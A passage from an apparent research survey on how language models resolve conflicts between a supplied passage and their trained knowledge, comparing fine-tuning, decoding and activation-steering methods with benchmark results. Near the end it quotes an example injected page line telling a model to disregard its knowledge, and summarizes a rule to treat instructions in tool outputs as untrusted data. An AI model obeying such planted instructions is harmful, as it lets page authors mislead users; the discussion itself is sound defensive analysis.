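where s₊ is the similarity between the representations of the correct answer and its paraphrase, sᵢ is the similarity between the correct answer and the i-th bad one, and τ controls how much small differences count. Training pulls the faithful answers together and pushes the others away.

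SI-FACT raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 57.3% to 76.0% on one set of misleading passages, and from 39.9% to 54.2% on another. The best competing method, which boosts the words that the passage makes more probable as the model writes, reached 69.8% and 52.9%. Fu compares SI-FACT only with prompts and other methods that need no training, so ordinary fine-tuning on the same SQuAD passages might have done as well.

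**ParamMute.** Huang and colleagues intervene in the network before they train it. They looked at the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had identified as the main store of factual knowledge, and found that some in the later part of the network were more active when the model ignored a passage. ParamMute switches off eight of them. It then trains the model on ordinary question-answering data with two losses of equal weight:

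- −log P(y | q, c), which rewards the correct answer y given the question q and passage c.
- max(0, γ − log P(y | q, c) + log P(y | q)), which penalizes the model unless the passage makes that answer more probable by a set margin, γ.

The second loss compares the same answer with and without the passage, whereas Context-DPO compares two answers under one condition. The model can therefore reduce the second loss by becoming worse at giving the answer without the passage, even though the answer is true. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to the model. For correct answers without a passage, perplexity rose from 28 in the original model to 262 after they switched off the layers, and was too large to report after training. They present this as successful recalibration, but it would be a serious drawback in a general assistant.

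Either step alone gave most of the gain. Over six datasets of true passages that corrected the model, the full method gave the passage's answer 69.5% of the time, the same as training without switching off layers. Switching off layers without the training gave 68.6%. The full method produced slightly fewer answers from memory.

In *REFO*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also have the model create its own preference pairs. The model answers questions taken from web searches, once with the supporting document and once without it. A separate model scores how well the document supports each answer, and the researchers keep the pair if the answer given with the document scores sufficiently higher. They train the model on these pairs with DPO, then form new pairs by preferring the current model's answers to those of its previous version, and repeat.

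Their attention-based version multiplies the number inside σ in the DPO loss by Rᵏ. R measures how much the model attends to the context, as opposed to the words it has already written, while producing the preferred answer. They divide this by the dataset average, so R is above 1 when the model attends to the context more than usual. The exponent k sets how strongly R affects the loss.

On substituted Natural Questions passages, this framework raised Llama-3-8B's score from 73.5% to 90.1% with ordinary DPO and to 88.2% with the attention-based loss. Context-DPO reached 82.8%. The attention term sped up early training, but in this test it improved the final score only on Qwen2.5 and Mistral and lowered it on Llama.

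**Latent probing.** *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* starts by detecting conflicts between the passage and the model's parametric knowledge. GPT-4o splits the passage into single statements, and software keeps those most relevant to the question. A small classifier, or probe, then examines the model's internal state as it processes each statement and predicts whether the statement contradicts that knowledge. Software puts markers around the statements the probe flags. Fine-tuning combines the usual loss for predicting the answer with a second loss that falls as the model pays more attention to the marked statements.

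With Llama-3.1-8B, exact match on ConFiQA's single-fact questions rose from 49.0% to 91.7%, compared with 76.7% for Context-DPO, 77.7% for CANOE and 73.2% for ParamMute. On ordinary SQuAD passages, it rose from 46.0% to 53.3%. The method's response to a detected conflict is debatable. The probe would flag the claim that London is the capital of France, which could be a reason to warn the user, but the training makes the model attend to that claim more.

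All six papers count it as a success when a model gives the answer stated in a false passage. None reports a test that counts this as an error, so their results can't show how much easier the training makes it to mislead a model.

### How well the results compare

The papers often test the same model on the same benchmark, yet their scores differ widely. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on ConFiQA's single-fact questions:

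| Paper | Untuned | After Context-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Bi and colleagues | 35.8% | 69.7% |
| Huang and colleagues (ParamMute) | 26.2% | 81.8% |
| Wang and colleagues (REFO) | 81.9% | 89.6% |

The gain from Context-DPO is 34 points in one paper, 56 in another and 8 in a third. Scoring rules explain part of the difference, since Bi and colleagues reject replies that also mention the original answer. The training data also differed, because Huang and colleagues built their own preference pairs from ordinary passages. Scores from one paper are therefore a poor guide to scores from another.

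The ParamMute results also undercut the claim that imitation fails. On single false facts, KAFT did as well as Context-DPO, and supervised fine-tuning on true passages came within 4 points of it. On the two sets of chained facts, both imitation methods beat Context-DPO, KAFT by 5 points on one and 9 on the other. Preference pairs may still help when training data is limited, but this comparison gives little reason to think they are necessary.

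### What the reward teaches

A model could earn Context-DPO's reward either by reading the passage or by choosing whichever answer differs from the one it remembers. The training pairs don't distinguish between these two rules, because every passage is false and every rejected response is true.

In some of the examples that Bi and colleagues print, training replaced a familiar answer with an unfamiliar one even though the passage supported both. One edited passage calls Angela Merkel a UNICEF Goodwill Ambassador but also describes her as leader of the CDU, her political party. Asked what position she held in the party, the original Mistral model answered that she was its leader, which Bi and colleagues label stubborn. The trained model answered "UNICEF Goodwill Ambassador". In another example, the passage credits Dan Romer with the score of *Raiders of the Lost Ark* and then praises "Williams'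 music". Training changed Llama-2's answer from John Williams to Romer. A few examples can't establish how often this happens.

Tests on true passages suggest that the models didn't learn to avoid familiar answers in general. That habit would lower accuracy when the passage and memory agree, as Goyal and colleagues found when they added counterfactual examples to Alpaca. In Si and colleagues' tests, Context-DPO left Llama-3's accuracy on true ConFiQA passages almost unchanged, at 59.5% compared with 59.3%, while accuracy on false ones rose by 15 points. Llama-3 seems to have learned to prefer the stated answer over the remembered one without getting much better at reading. This explanation fits Qwen2.5-7B less well, because its accuracy rose by about 10 points on both true and false passages.

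CANOE's reward seems to have mainly taught the model to find an answer in a text and state it clearly. Llama-3 gained 26 points on true passages and 23 on false ones, so most of the improvement probably had little to do with resolving conflicts. When Si and colleagues replaced the counterfactual training examples with factual ones, the model kept about three quarters of its average gain on short-answer tasks.

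Irrelevant passages would better distinguish a model that reads well from one that favors any stated answer. Given a question about British art and a passage about Norman art, the first should recognize that the passage doesn't answer the question, while the second will take a plausible phrase from it. KAFT trains on such passages, but the passages used to train Context-DPO and CANOE always contain the expected answer. In Si and colleagues' tests with retrieved passages, which sometimes lack the answer, Context-DPO lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points and CANOE raised it by 5 to 7. They don't report separate results for the questions with missing answers, so the average could hide a tendency to pick a wrong name from the passage.

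None of these rewards depends on whether the passage is true. Another method, CR-DPO, instead rewards a model for relying on the right source.

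## Can one model be told when to follow the context and when to ignore it?

Methods such as KAFT, with its fixed order of priority, and Context-DPO train a single policy into a model's weights. A single policy can suit a product with one job, but not a user who wants an opinion piece summarized and then criticized. The alternative is to train a model to accept a setting that someone chooses at each use, perhaps one like Wang, Bai and colleagues' context indicator.

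### One passage, two instructions

Minder and colleagues designed a task, controllable context sensitivity, that tests such a setting directly. Each prompt contains a passage, a question and an intent instruction, which tells the model either to consider only the context or to ignore it. Each passage and question pair appears twice, once with each instruction, and the correct answer differs between the two. If the passage is "The capital of France is London", the model should answer London under the first instruction and Paris under the second.

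A language model wrote most of the passages, each around a false fact. One describes Bamako as the capital of Lima and praises its Peruvian cuisine. The model being tested has to complete "Bamako, the capital of" with "Lima" if it is told to follow the passage, or "Mali" if it is told to ignore it.

A model could satisfy Context-DPO's training pairs by always following the passage or by always avoiding familiar answers. Either strategy fails half the time here, so the model has to use the instruction.

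Minder and colleagues score the task by pair accuracy, the share of passage-question pairs for which the model answers correctly under both instructions. The next table applies pair accuracy to four imaginary models and the London passage.

| Model's habit | "Only the context" | "Ignore the context" | Ordinary accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the passage | London (right) | London (wrong) | 50% | 0% |
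| Always answers from memory | Paris (wrong) | Paris (right) | 50% | 0% |
| Picks either city at random | Right half the time | Right half the time | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the instruction | London (right) | Paris (right) | 100% | 100% |

A model that always follows the context therefore scores zero on pair accuracy, although its memorization ratio would be ideal. A model that is right 90% of the time under each instruction gets only 81% of the pairs right if its errors are independent. A model also fails a pair if it cannot answer the question closed-book, so the score depends on both instruction-following and knowledge.

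### Fine-tuning and demonstrations

The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the task either by fine-tuning it on 2,048 examples, updating only the attention parts of the network, or by putting ten demonstrations in the prompt without changing the weights. The demonstrations included matched pairs, in which the answer for the Bamako passage was "Lima" under one instruction and "Mali" under the other.

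On new questions from the training dataset, pair accuracy was about 90% after fine-tuning and 88% with demonstrations. Ten examples seem enough to teach the model to respond to the instruction, at least on questions of the same kind.

On a dataset of questions that need an extra reasoning step, accuracy fell a little with fine-tuning and a lot with demonstrations. In one passage, London is the capital of France and Tunis is in the same country as London, and the question is which country Tunis is in.

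Both did much worse on arithmetic. In these prompts, the passage redefines a number in the question. If the question is (5 + 1)/2 and the passage states that 5 = 9, the answer is 3 when the model ignores the passage and 5 when it follows it. The test is artificial, since few documents redefine numbers, but it separates following a passage from copying from it. The passage doesn't give 5 as the answer, so the model has to use the false statement in a calculation.

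Minder and colleagues also tried replacing the sentence that gives the setting with a line reading "Context weight: 1" or "Context weight: 0". Fine-tuning worked well with either form. A model trained on the numerical weights also followed the verbal instructions, but one trained on the verbal instructions struggled with the weights. The researchers find this unsurprising because a chat model has already learned to follow sentences, whereas "Context weight: 0" means little to it before fine-tuning. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model had even more trouble with unfamiliar weights, while Google's Gemma-2 9B had less.

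A developer who wants to offer deference as a numerical control in the prompt would have to train the model on that control. These experiments used only the two end values, so they don't show what a model would do with a weight of 0.5.

### Finding where the instruction takes effect

The second half of the study is about where in the fine-tuned Llama model the instruction takes effect. At each position in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers. Attention blocks bring in information from earlier positions. The model predicts the next word from the list at the last position, so the instruction has to influence the numbers there.

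To find out which layers bring it in, the researchers used activation patching, which works like this:

1. Run the model on the London prompt with the "ignore" instruction, and save what each attention block adds at the last position.
2. Run it again with the "only listen to the context" instruction, but in some layers replace the attention block's output with the saved one.
3. Check whether the answer changes from London to Paris. The two prompts differ only in the instruction, so if it does, the replaced layers carry the difference.

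A model with L layers has 2^L possible sets of layers, far too many to try. The researchers' search program starts at the first layer and extends the patched range until the saved run's answer becomes likely somewhere in the network. It then trims layers from the start of the range as long as the effect remains, and finally adds any later layers that suppress the answer again.

Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. Those layers might load the answer itself or record only which source to use. To find out which, the researchers translated the model's intermediate states into word probabilities. "London" stayed improbable until after layer 24, which suggests that layers 12 to 16 encode only which source to use, and later layers retrieve the answer.

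The evidence is less clear-cut for the remembered answer. When Minder and colleagues kept the "ignore" instruction and changed the question from France to Italy, they traced the new answer mainly to layers 13 to 18 and layer 24. Some of those layers also carry the instruction. Layer 24 seems to matter for both the remembered answer and the one from the context, and they suggest that it loads one or the other depending on the decision it receives.

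### Replacing the instruction with one number

If the decision is only between "context" and "memory", a single number might be enough to record it. Minder and colleagues looked for that number in the residual stream after layer 16, the last layer of the range. They searched for a direction u, a vector of length 1. The number is the dot product u·h, where h is the residual stream at the last token position.

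They learned u by a more selective kind of patching. Take a target prompt with one instruction and a source prompt with the other. The software leaves the target's residual stream alone except along u, where it inserts the value from the source:

h_new = h_target − (u·h_target)u + (u·h_source)u

Training keeps the model's weights frozen and adjusts u until the patched model gives the source prompt's answer. For the London prompt, it finds the one direction along which a swap changes the answer from London to Paris.

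A single number can't encode the names of all the possible cities, countries and manufacturers in the dataset. If swapping it makes the model switch to the other source's answer across many questions, the number must control which source the model uses, and the answer itself must come from elsewhere. This result is more persuasive than the one from patching whole layers, because those layers could have carried over part of the answer.

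Once the researchers had u, they no longer needed a source prompt. They removed the intent instruction from the prompt and set the value by hand:

h_new = h − (u·h)u + c·u

Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, (3, 4), and u were (1, 0). Setting c to −6 would change only the first entry, giving (−6, 4). For Llama, the researchers tried values on a separate set of questions and chose c = 6 for following the context and c = −6 for ignoring it. If the prompt says only that the capital of France is London and asks for the capital, the model should answer London with c = 6 and Paris with c = −6.

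Setting this one number in one layer gave the fine-tuned model a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% with the written instruction (somewhat above the roughly 90% in the earlier comparison). Setting the number therefore recovered most of the instruction's effect, but a developer who has already fine-tuned the model would still get higher accuracy with the written instruction.

The ordinary instruct model, which had never trained on the task, reached 73% when given the direction from its fine-tuned version, far above its score with written instructions. The direction worked even better on the base model, the version before any chat training, when the prompt included ten demonstrations. Without demonstrations, the base model scored 0% because it hadn't learned to respond to such prompts. The direction had relatively little effect on a fine-tuned version of the base model, perhaps because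 its weights differed most from those of the model on which the researchers learned the direction.

Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B also have directions that work, and these carry over to the versions without fine-tuning. The settings differ by model: Mistral needed −5 for context and 5 for memory, the reverse of Llama's signs, and Gemma needed 150 and −100. In all three families, the versions of a model that did better on the task also had a larger gap along u between the two written instructions, with a correlation of 0.908 for Llama. A model that doesn't follow the instruction may therefore be failing to represent it at this point in the network.

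Minder and colleagues conclude that the ability to choose a source already exists in the untuned model and that the direction may be fundamental to language models. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) is more cautious about a similar finding. It applies the method to models that answer questions about images, where the picture conflicts with what the model learned in training. Across six models, steering without an instruction raised average pair accuracy from 14.7% to 37.7%, and a random direction didn't help. But because training produced the direction, the paper claims only that such control is reachable, not that the original models were already steerable. The same caution seems right for Llama, since its 73% shows that the untuned network responds to the number set along the direction, but not that it normally uses that number.

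Both fine-tuning and steering work better when the model can copy the answer from the context. In the arithmetic task, the models did better with "(5 + 1)/2 = 7", which states the answer, than with "5 + 1 = 8", which leaves the model to divide by two. According to the paper, researchers still need to find out how well a model can use the context as one step in a chain of reasoning. A switch that mainly controls copying wouldn't be enough for, say, a contract tool that has to combine a notice period in one clause with a start date in another.

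### From a switch to a dial

Minder and colleagues' method chooses between the context and the model's own knowledge. A designer may want something in between, such as a general assistant that follows most passages but keeps the facts it is surest of. *Parameters vs. Context* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CK-PLUG, which offers a continuous setting. It adjusts the probabilities from which the model picks each word, and leaves the weights and internal state unchanged.

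At each step, the software computes the next-word probabilities twice, with the passage (p_with) and without it (p_without). If the passage has made the model less certain, the software treats this as a sign of conflict and scores each candidate word by

α · log p_without + (1 − α) · log(p_with / p_without)

The first term favours words the model would choose from memory, and the second favours words the passage has made more likely. At α = 1 only the first term counts, and at α = 0 only the second does. At α = 0.5 the p_without terms cancel, so the candidate words keep their order from the ordinary model.

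Intermediate values of α change how many questions the model answers from the passage, rather than blending the two answers. Suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 90% and London 1% without the passage, and 40% and 50% with it. London then scores higher until α reaches about 0.51; above that, Paris does. The switch would come at a different α for a question on which the model was less sure of its own answer or more influenced by the passage.

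Across a whole test set, CK-PLUG appears to give smooth control. On Natural Questions passages with substituted answers, Llama-3-8B's memorization ratio was 43.5% in normal use. With CK-PLUG, the ratio rose roughly linearly with α, from 9.9% at α = 0 to 42.1% at 0.5 and 71.9% at 1.

The method depends on intervening only where it detects a conflict. When the researchers applied the formula to every word at α = 0, the share of Llama-3's replies that contained either the passage's answer or the original one fell from 82.4% to 53.8%. Even with the detector, extreme settings can distort the wording. In one example with α = 0, Llama-3 gives the false passage's answer but turns "Prague" into "Pragma", presumably because the formula penalizes whatever would have been likely without the passage, including ordinary spelling.

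*Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models* (2025) uses small auxiliary models to make a larger model more or less sensitive to context. Compared with no steering, a setting of −2 lowered the context-sensitivity score by 15.9 points for a Llama model and 32.8 for a Qwen model. The same setting can have quite different effects on two models, so a developer would have to calibrate it for each one.

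### How well the settings hold up elsewhere

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on the same questions. They also find a single direction, but without a fine-tuned model or an intent instruction. They average the model's internal state over many questions asked alone, average it again with a contradicting passage before each question, and subtract one average from the other. Adding a multiple of the difference to the model's internal state pushes it towards answering from memory, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the passage.

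The next table shows results for Natural Questions passages with substituted answers. The first figure in each cell is the share of replies that gave only the remembered answer when the researchers steered the model towards memory. The second is the share that gave only the passage's answer when they steered it towards the passage.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.7% / 49.4% | 46.5% / 36.7% |
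| Minder and colleagues | 53.5% / 52.3% | 50.8% / 46.1% |
| CK-PLUG | 54.5% / 53.4% | 52.9% / 55.2% |
| Lou and colleagues | 56.8% / 55.5% | 54.6% / 56.0% |

All three methods move the models in the intended direction, with similar, modest results. A pair counts as correct only if both settings work, so pair accuracy can't exceed the lower figure in a cell. For Minder and colleagues' method on Llama, pair accuracy is therefore at most 52.3%, compared with 73% for the untuned model in their own test.

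The gap could have several causes. Minder and colleagues asked for a single word, while Lou and colleagues searched the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each reply and gave no credit when both answers appeared. The models may also never have known some of the answers. Whatever the causes, designers can't count on getting the cleaner result with ordinary documents.

Lou and colleagues also tested what the direction represents. They built a control direction without any conflict, by comparing questions alone with questions that followed an irrelevant passage. On one dataset, steering towards memory raised remembered answers from 15.9% to 86.5% with the original direction and to 74.0% with the control. Much of this effect therefore seems to come from making the model behave as if no text preceded the question. Steering towards the passage raised the passage's answers from 81.7%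 to 96.5% with the original direction, but only to 83.2% with the control.

Leaving the steering on can also make the model less accurate. On questions that the model always answered correctly when no passage contradicted it, steering towards the passage lowered accuracy to between 85.5% and 91.7%, depending on the dataset. Steering towards memory lowered it to between 80.8% and 98.0%, even though those questions called for memory. An application would do better to steer only when it has a reason to.

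### Who should hold the setting?

For most commercial models, a written instruction is the only practical way to tell the model when to follow the context and when to ignore it. Steering along a direction requires access to the model's internal state, and CK-PLUG requires its word probabilities with and without the passage. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can't be used by developers who reach a closed model through its provider's interface.

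Model companies' guides advise developers on how to tell a model when to follow the context. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that a model may revert to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, and recommends telling the model that the context is the only source of truth for the session. The guide's sample prompt forbids the model from using its own knowledge or inferring anything from the facts provided. But the guide also warns that a broad ban on inference can make a model fail at basic logic and arithmetic. A tool for reading company accounts that used the sample prompt might not subtract costs from revenue, for example.

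Users' instructions will sometimes contradict the developer's. OpenAI's models are meant to resolve such conflicts by following a chain of command, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as giving each instruction a level of authority and favouring the higher level. Developers rank above users. Within that order, OpenAI (2025) expects a model to obey both, except in specific categories such as requests for help with violence. If the developer of a benefits website restricts the model to official documents, the model should not follow a user's request to ignore them.

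That ranking makes sense for limiting what a model may do, because the developer knows where the documents come from and is responsible for the product. It works less well for choosing the setting for each question. The developer of a reading assistant can't know in advance whether a user wants an article's argument or its weaknesses, but the user's question usually makes this plain. The developer could sensibly choose a default and decide which settings to allow, then let the application or the user choose among them. If the developer allows only one, the interface should make that clear. Otherwise someone who asks whether France's capital is really London may take "yes" as a judgement about France when the tool is only repeating the document's claim.

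The instruction to follow or ignore a passage should not come from the passage itself. A web page could contain the sentence "Disregard what you know and rely only on this page", which is an intent instruction from whoever wrote the page. Under the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, models should assume that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and treat any instructions inside them as information. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which comments on a later version, summarizes the default as ignoring untrusted data. That default must apply to a document's instructions and not its facts, because otherwise a model could never answer from a search result. Under this rule, a model would not rely more on a web page because the page instructs it to, but the rule doesn't settle whether the model should believe what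 the page says about France.

Software could also hold the setting. CK-PLUG has an automatic mode that computes α for each word from the model's uncertainty (measured as entropy, H) with and without the passage:

α = H_with / (H_without + H_with)

The less certain the model becomes after reading the passage, the more weight its memory receives. Bi, Liu and colleagues compared this method with ordinary retrieval on four models and six tasks, and found that it improved 20 of the 24 scores, mostly by a point or two and at most by 6.4 points. But the software intervenes only when the passage has made the model less certain, and in those cases the formula always gives an α above 0.5. The automatic mode can therefore shift a model towards its memory but never towards the passage. It also does nothing about a false passage that makes the model more confident.

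## Do the effects carry over to other tasks and to newer models?

Most of the results so far come from tests that closely resemble the training data or the demonstrations. Developers also need to know what happens when the questions, the task, the wording or the model changes. For each method, the table lists the training data or demonstrations and the hardest transfer test among the reported results. The KAFT row uses *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark described below.

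| Method | What it learned from | Hardest transfer test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion plus instruction prompt | Nothing (wording only) | Chained facts, on the newer Llama-3-8B | Passage answers rose from 14.9% to 16.8% |
| Counterfactual passages added to Alpaca | Passages with substituted names | Familiar sayings with a new ending | No improvement |
| KAFT-style fine-tuning | Relevant, false, irrelevant and empty contexts | Checking claims against web evidence | Much smaller gains than on synthetic conflicts |
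| Context-DPO | Pairs of responses to false passages | Multiple choice with false passages | Accuracy fell from 52.0% to 37.5% |
| CANOE | Short questions about Wikidata facts | News summaries | Faithful summaries rose from 64.2% to 74.4% |
| Fine-tuning on intent instructions | Questions with a "follow" or "ignore" line | Arithmetic with redefined numbers | Far below the 90% on familiar questions |

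The effects usually carry over to new questions of the same kind. Context-DPO, for instance, worked well on Natural Questions passages, which weren't in its training data. They carry over much less reliably when the model has to do something different with the passage. CANOE is the main exception, perhaps because it trains on several kinds of passage and rewards long answers as well as short ones.

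### Reasoning from a false premise

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tests whether models can combine a premise given in context with facts they already know, and whether fine-tuning helps. For example, to answer "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", a model has to accept the false premise about Paris but still remember that the tower is in Paris.

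The researchers' main test used yes-or-no questions about causes, so guessing would score 50%. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with step-by-step explanations.

| Premise | Question | Without fine-tuning | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces knowledge: heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
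| Adds to it: heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% | About 90% |
| Contradicts it: heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain help cacti grow? | Near 50% | Slightly higher |
| Irrelevant: fatty food causes heart attacks | Does heavy rain lead to flooding? | High | Higher than before |

Fine-tuning helped most when the premise supplied new information and hardly at all when the premise contradicted what the model knew. When the premise was irrelevant, fine-tuning made GPT-4o more accurate but made the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B less accurate.

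The near-chance scores on contradictions may exaggerate the problem. A model that answers "no" when asked whether heavy rain "logically" causes cactus growth could be describing the real world or doubting that a larger desert means more cacti. The Eiffel Tower question is less ambiguous, and the researchers used questions with that structure in a second experiment.

For this experiment, they trained small networks from scratch on an invented world of entities and relations. Each network learned all the individual facts and trained until it could also combine two facts to reach conclusions it hadn't seen. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions that came with a premise changing one fact. The questions were of three kinds, in equal numbers. These are the researchers' real-world equivalents:

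| Question | Correct answer | Answer if the model repeats the premise's country |
|---|---|---|
| If Paris were in Spain, what language would people speak there? | Spanish | Spain (wrong) |
| If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | Italy | Italy (right) |
| If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand? | France | Canada (wrong) |

The network quickly learned to repeat the entity in the premise, which gave it high accuracy on questions like the one about Italy. But it didn't learn to judge when a premise was relevant. It never became good at questions with an irrelevant premise, even though these made up a third of its training data and it could combine the same kinds of facts before fine-tuning.

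Fine-tuning doesn't always cause this much forgetting. When Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the network to write out its intermediate steps, with no false premise, it reached 100% accuracy. When they mixed the false premises into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy approached 100% even on the worst of the three kinds of question, so the network could learn the skill that fine-tuning had failed to teach. Accuracy rose faster when a special marker identified the false premises.

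KAFT, by contrast, used fine-tuning to make large models more robust to irrelevant passages. One possible reason is that many of KAFT's irrelevant passages were clearly about a different topic. In the invented world, relevant and irrelevant premises have the same form, and the network sometimes has to recall a fact to tell them apart. Irrelevant search results can be just as hard to recognize.

### The same facts in different tasks

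In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues kept the facts constant and varied the task. They started from questions with at least two defensible answers and asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They treated the accepted answer as the model's belief and used a passage supporting the other answer to create the conflict.

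One question asks what most residents of Kodimunai, a village in India, do for a living. If the model believes the answer is fishing, the conflicting passage describes people working in IT, medicine and trading. The researchers used such passages in five tasks:

- Copy the sentence that answers the question.
- Answer only from the passage.
- Ignore the passage and answer from memory.
- Combine the passage with memory and report both answers.
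- Read two passages that disagree and report both answers.

They then lengthened the conflicting passage with a rationale that explains why the passage's answer is right. For Kodimunai, the rationale describes rising education levels and better links to nearby cities. It is part of the passage, not a request for the model to reason step by step. The table gives accuracy without and with the rationale.

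| Model | Answer only from the passage | Answer only from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% → 42.2% | 18.4% → 6.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 48.9% → 47.2% | 11.9% → 7.4% |
| OLMo2-13B | 16.0% → 20.2% | 31.6% → 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2% → 57.4% | 48.5% → 28.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.2% → 85.5% | 25.7% → 4.1% |

The rationale helped four of the five models when they were supposed to follow the passage and hurt all five when they weren't. The model it didn't help, OLMo2-7B, had only 177 questions. Repeating the original passage until it was as long as the version with the rationale also improved accuracy on the passage-only task, and it hurt the memory task less. The rationale may therefore help on the passage-only task partly because of repetition or length rather than the quality of its argument.

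Stronger instructions didn't reliably fix the problem. Compared with a neutral instruction, telling the model that it "MUST strictly and exclusively" use one source raised Mistral's average score from 46.5 to 49.5 but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5 to 30.8. Conflicts remained harmful under every wording.

Grading can also require a model to defer to context. A language model acting as a judge should compare an answer with the reference it is given, even if the reference contradicts what it learned in training. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, while the humans' agreement with each other was 0.90. Sun and colleagues found that some of GPT-4o's disagreements reflected its own knowledge. In one, it rejected an answer that repeated a passage's dangerous advice on toothache. Such errors could make a model look less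 faithful to its context than it is.

### Edited sentences and real documents

*CUB* compares seven ways of changing how models use context, including prompting and a version of KAFT, on 11 models ranging from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1. Its three datasets go from artificial to realistic. CounterFact has single-sentence statements, such as one giving a false birthplace for Barack Obama. The Natural Questions set has Wikipedia passages with substituted answers. DRUID pairs real claims with evidence from the internet, and the model has to say whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or is insufficient.

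On CounterFact's conflicts, prompting and fine-tuning brought every model that wasn't already perfect to a nearly perfect score. Neither gave comparable gains on the other datasets. Poorly chosen settings probably don't explain the difference, because Hagström and colleagues chose them separately for each dataset. But one of them, DRUID, also requires a different skill, since many of its conflicting examples have insufficient evidence and the model has to abstain instead of repeating a new fact.

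Averaged over all kinds of context, the gains on Natural Questions and DRUID were close to zero, since methods that helped with relevant passages tended to hurt with irrelevant ones, and vice versa. On Natural Questions, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B scored 74.2% on relevant passages but kept its closed-book answer on only 46.3% of irrelevant ones. A smaller Qwen model that checked the passage's relevance and its own answer in separate steps scored 59.1% on relevant passages and kept its closed-book answer on 73.3% of irrelevant ones. A developer's choice between the two methods would depend on how often their search system returns irrelevant text.

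*A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) gives another reason for caution about synthetic tests. On two synthetic datasets, Pythia and Llama models used evidence for a claim much more than evidence against it. But on DRUID, the models rarely moved away from the position the evidence supported. Some of their apparent resistance to opposing evidence may therefore come from how researchers write the conflicts.

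The drawbacks of fine-tuning seem to carry over fairly widely. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on health, economics, law and psychology, using increasing amounts of context. Training with more context improved accuracy when the test passage supported the right answer, but in all four subjects it generally reduced accuracy when the passage was missing or contradicted the right answer.

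### Newer models and a single sentence

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a preprint from May 2026 by a single author, tests five newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each conflict is one confident sentence, such as a statement that names the wrong director of a film. The paper divides experiments on conflict into three situations, which it calls regimes:

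1. The model sees only the sentence and the question. The paper argues that the quality of the evidence matters most here.
2. The model answers closed-book, then hears that a new source disagrees and sees the sentence. How well the model knows the fact matters most.
3. An instruction says which source to use, and this largely decides the answer.

The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. In cells with two figures, the first is for little-known subjects and the second for famous ones, as measured by Wikipedia page views.

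| Model | Sentence alone | After answering closed-book | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 98.7% | 95.3% / 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% / 98.7% | 94.6% / 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% / 97.3% | 96.0% / 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% / 94.0% | 64.4% / 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% / 72.0% | 84.6% / 53.8% | 50.6% |

Given the sentence alone, all of the five models except Llama 4 Maverick followed it 94% to 100% of the time, however famous the subject. In a separate test with 100 of the questions, all five followed the document 100% of the time when instructed to use only the document. The opposite instruction worked well on the three commercial models but only partly on the two openly available ones.

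In the second situation, Claude and GPT-5.5 resisted the false sentence more often when their own answer appeared as an earlier turn in the conversation. When the prompt instead quoted that answer after the words "You said", GPT-5.5 still gave the false answer 98.2% of the time. DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of these conversations, so its low figures don't mean that it usually kept its original answer.

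*FutureBench* shows that newer models can fall well below the near-ceiling rate. Its false passages are written as fluent news-style accounts, and its baseline prompt tells the model to give the answer it believes if the sources disagree. With this prompt, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time and OpenAI's o4-mini 33.9% on events from before their knowledge cutoffs. The rates rose to 74.8% and 87.0%, respectively, when the prompt told the models to check the passage but use it as the primary basis for the answer. On events after the cutoff, where the models rarely knew the answer, the rates were 92.0% and 80.5% even with the baseline prompt.

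### What is left for the older methods to fix

Zhou and colleagues and Li and colleagues designed their methods in 2022 and 2023 for models that often ignored the passage. On the short, plainly stated facts in *Three Regimes*, four of the newer models already follow the passage so often that a method could add at most six points.

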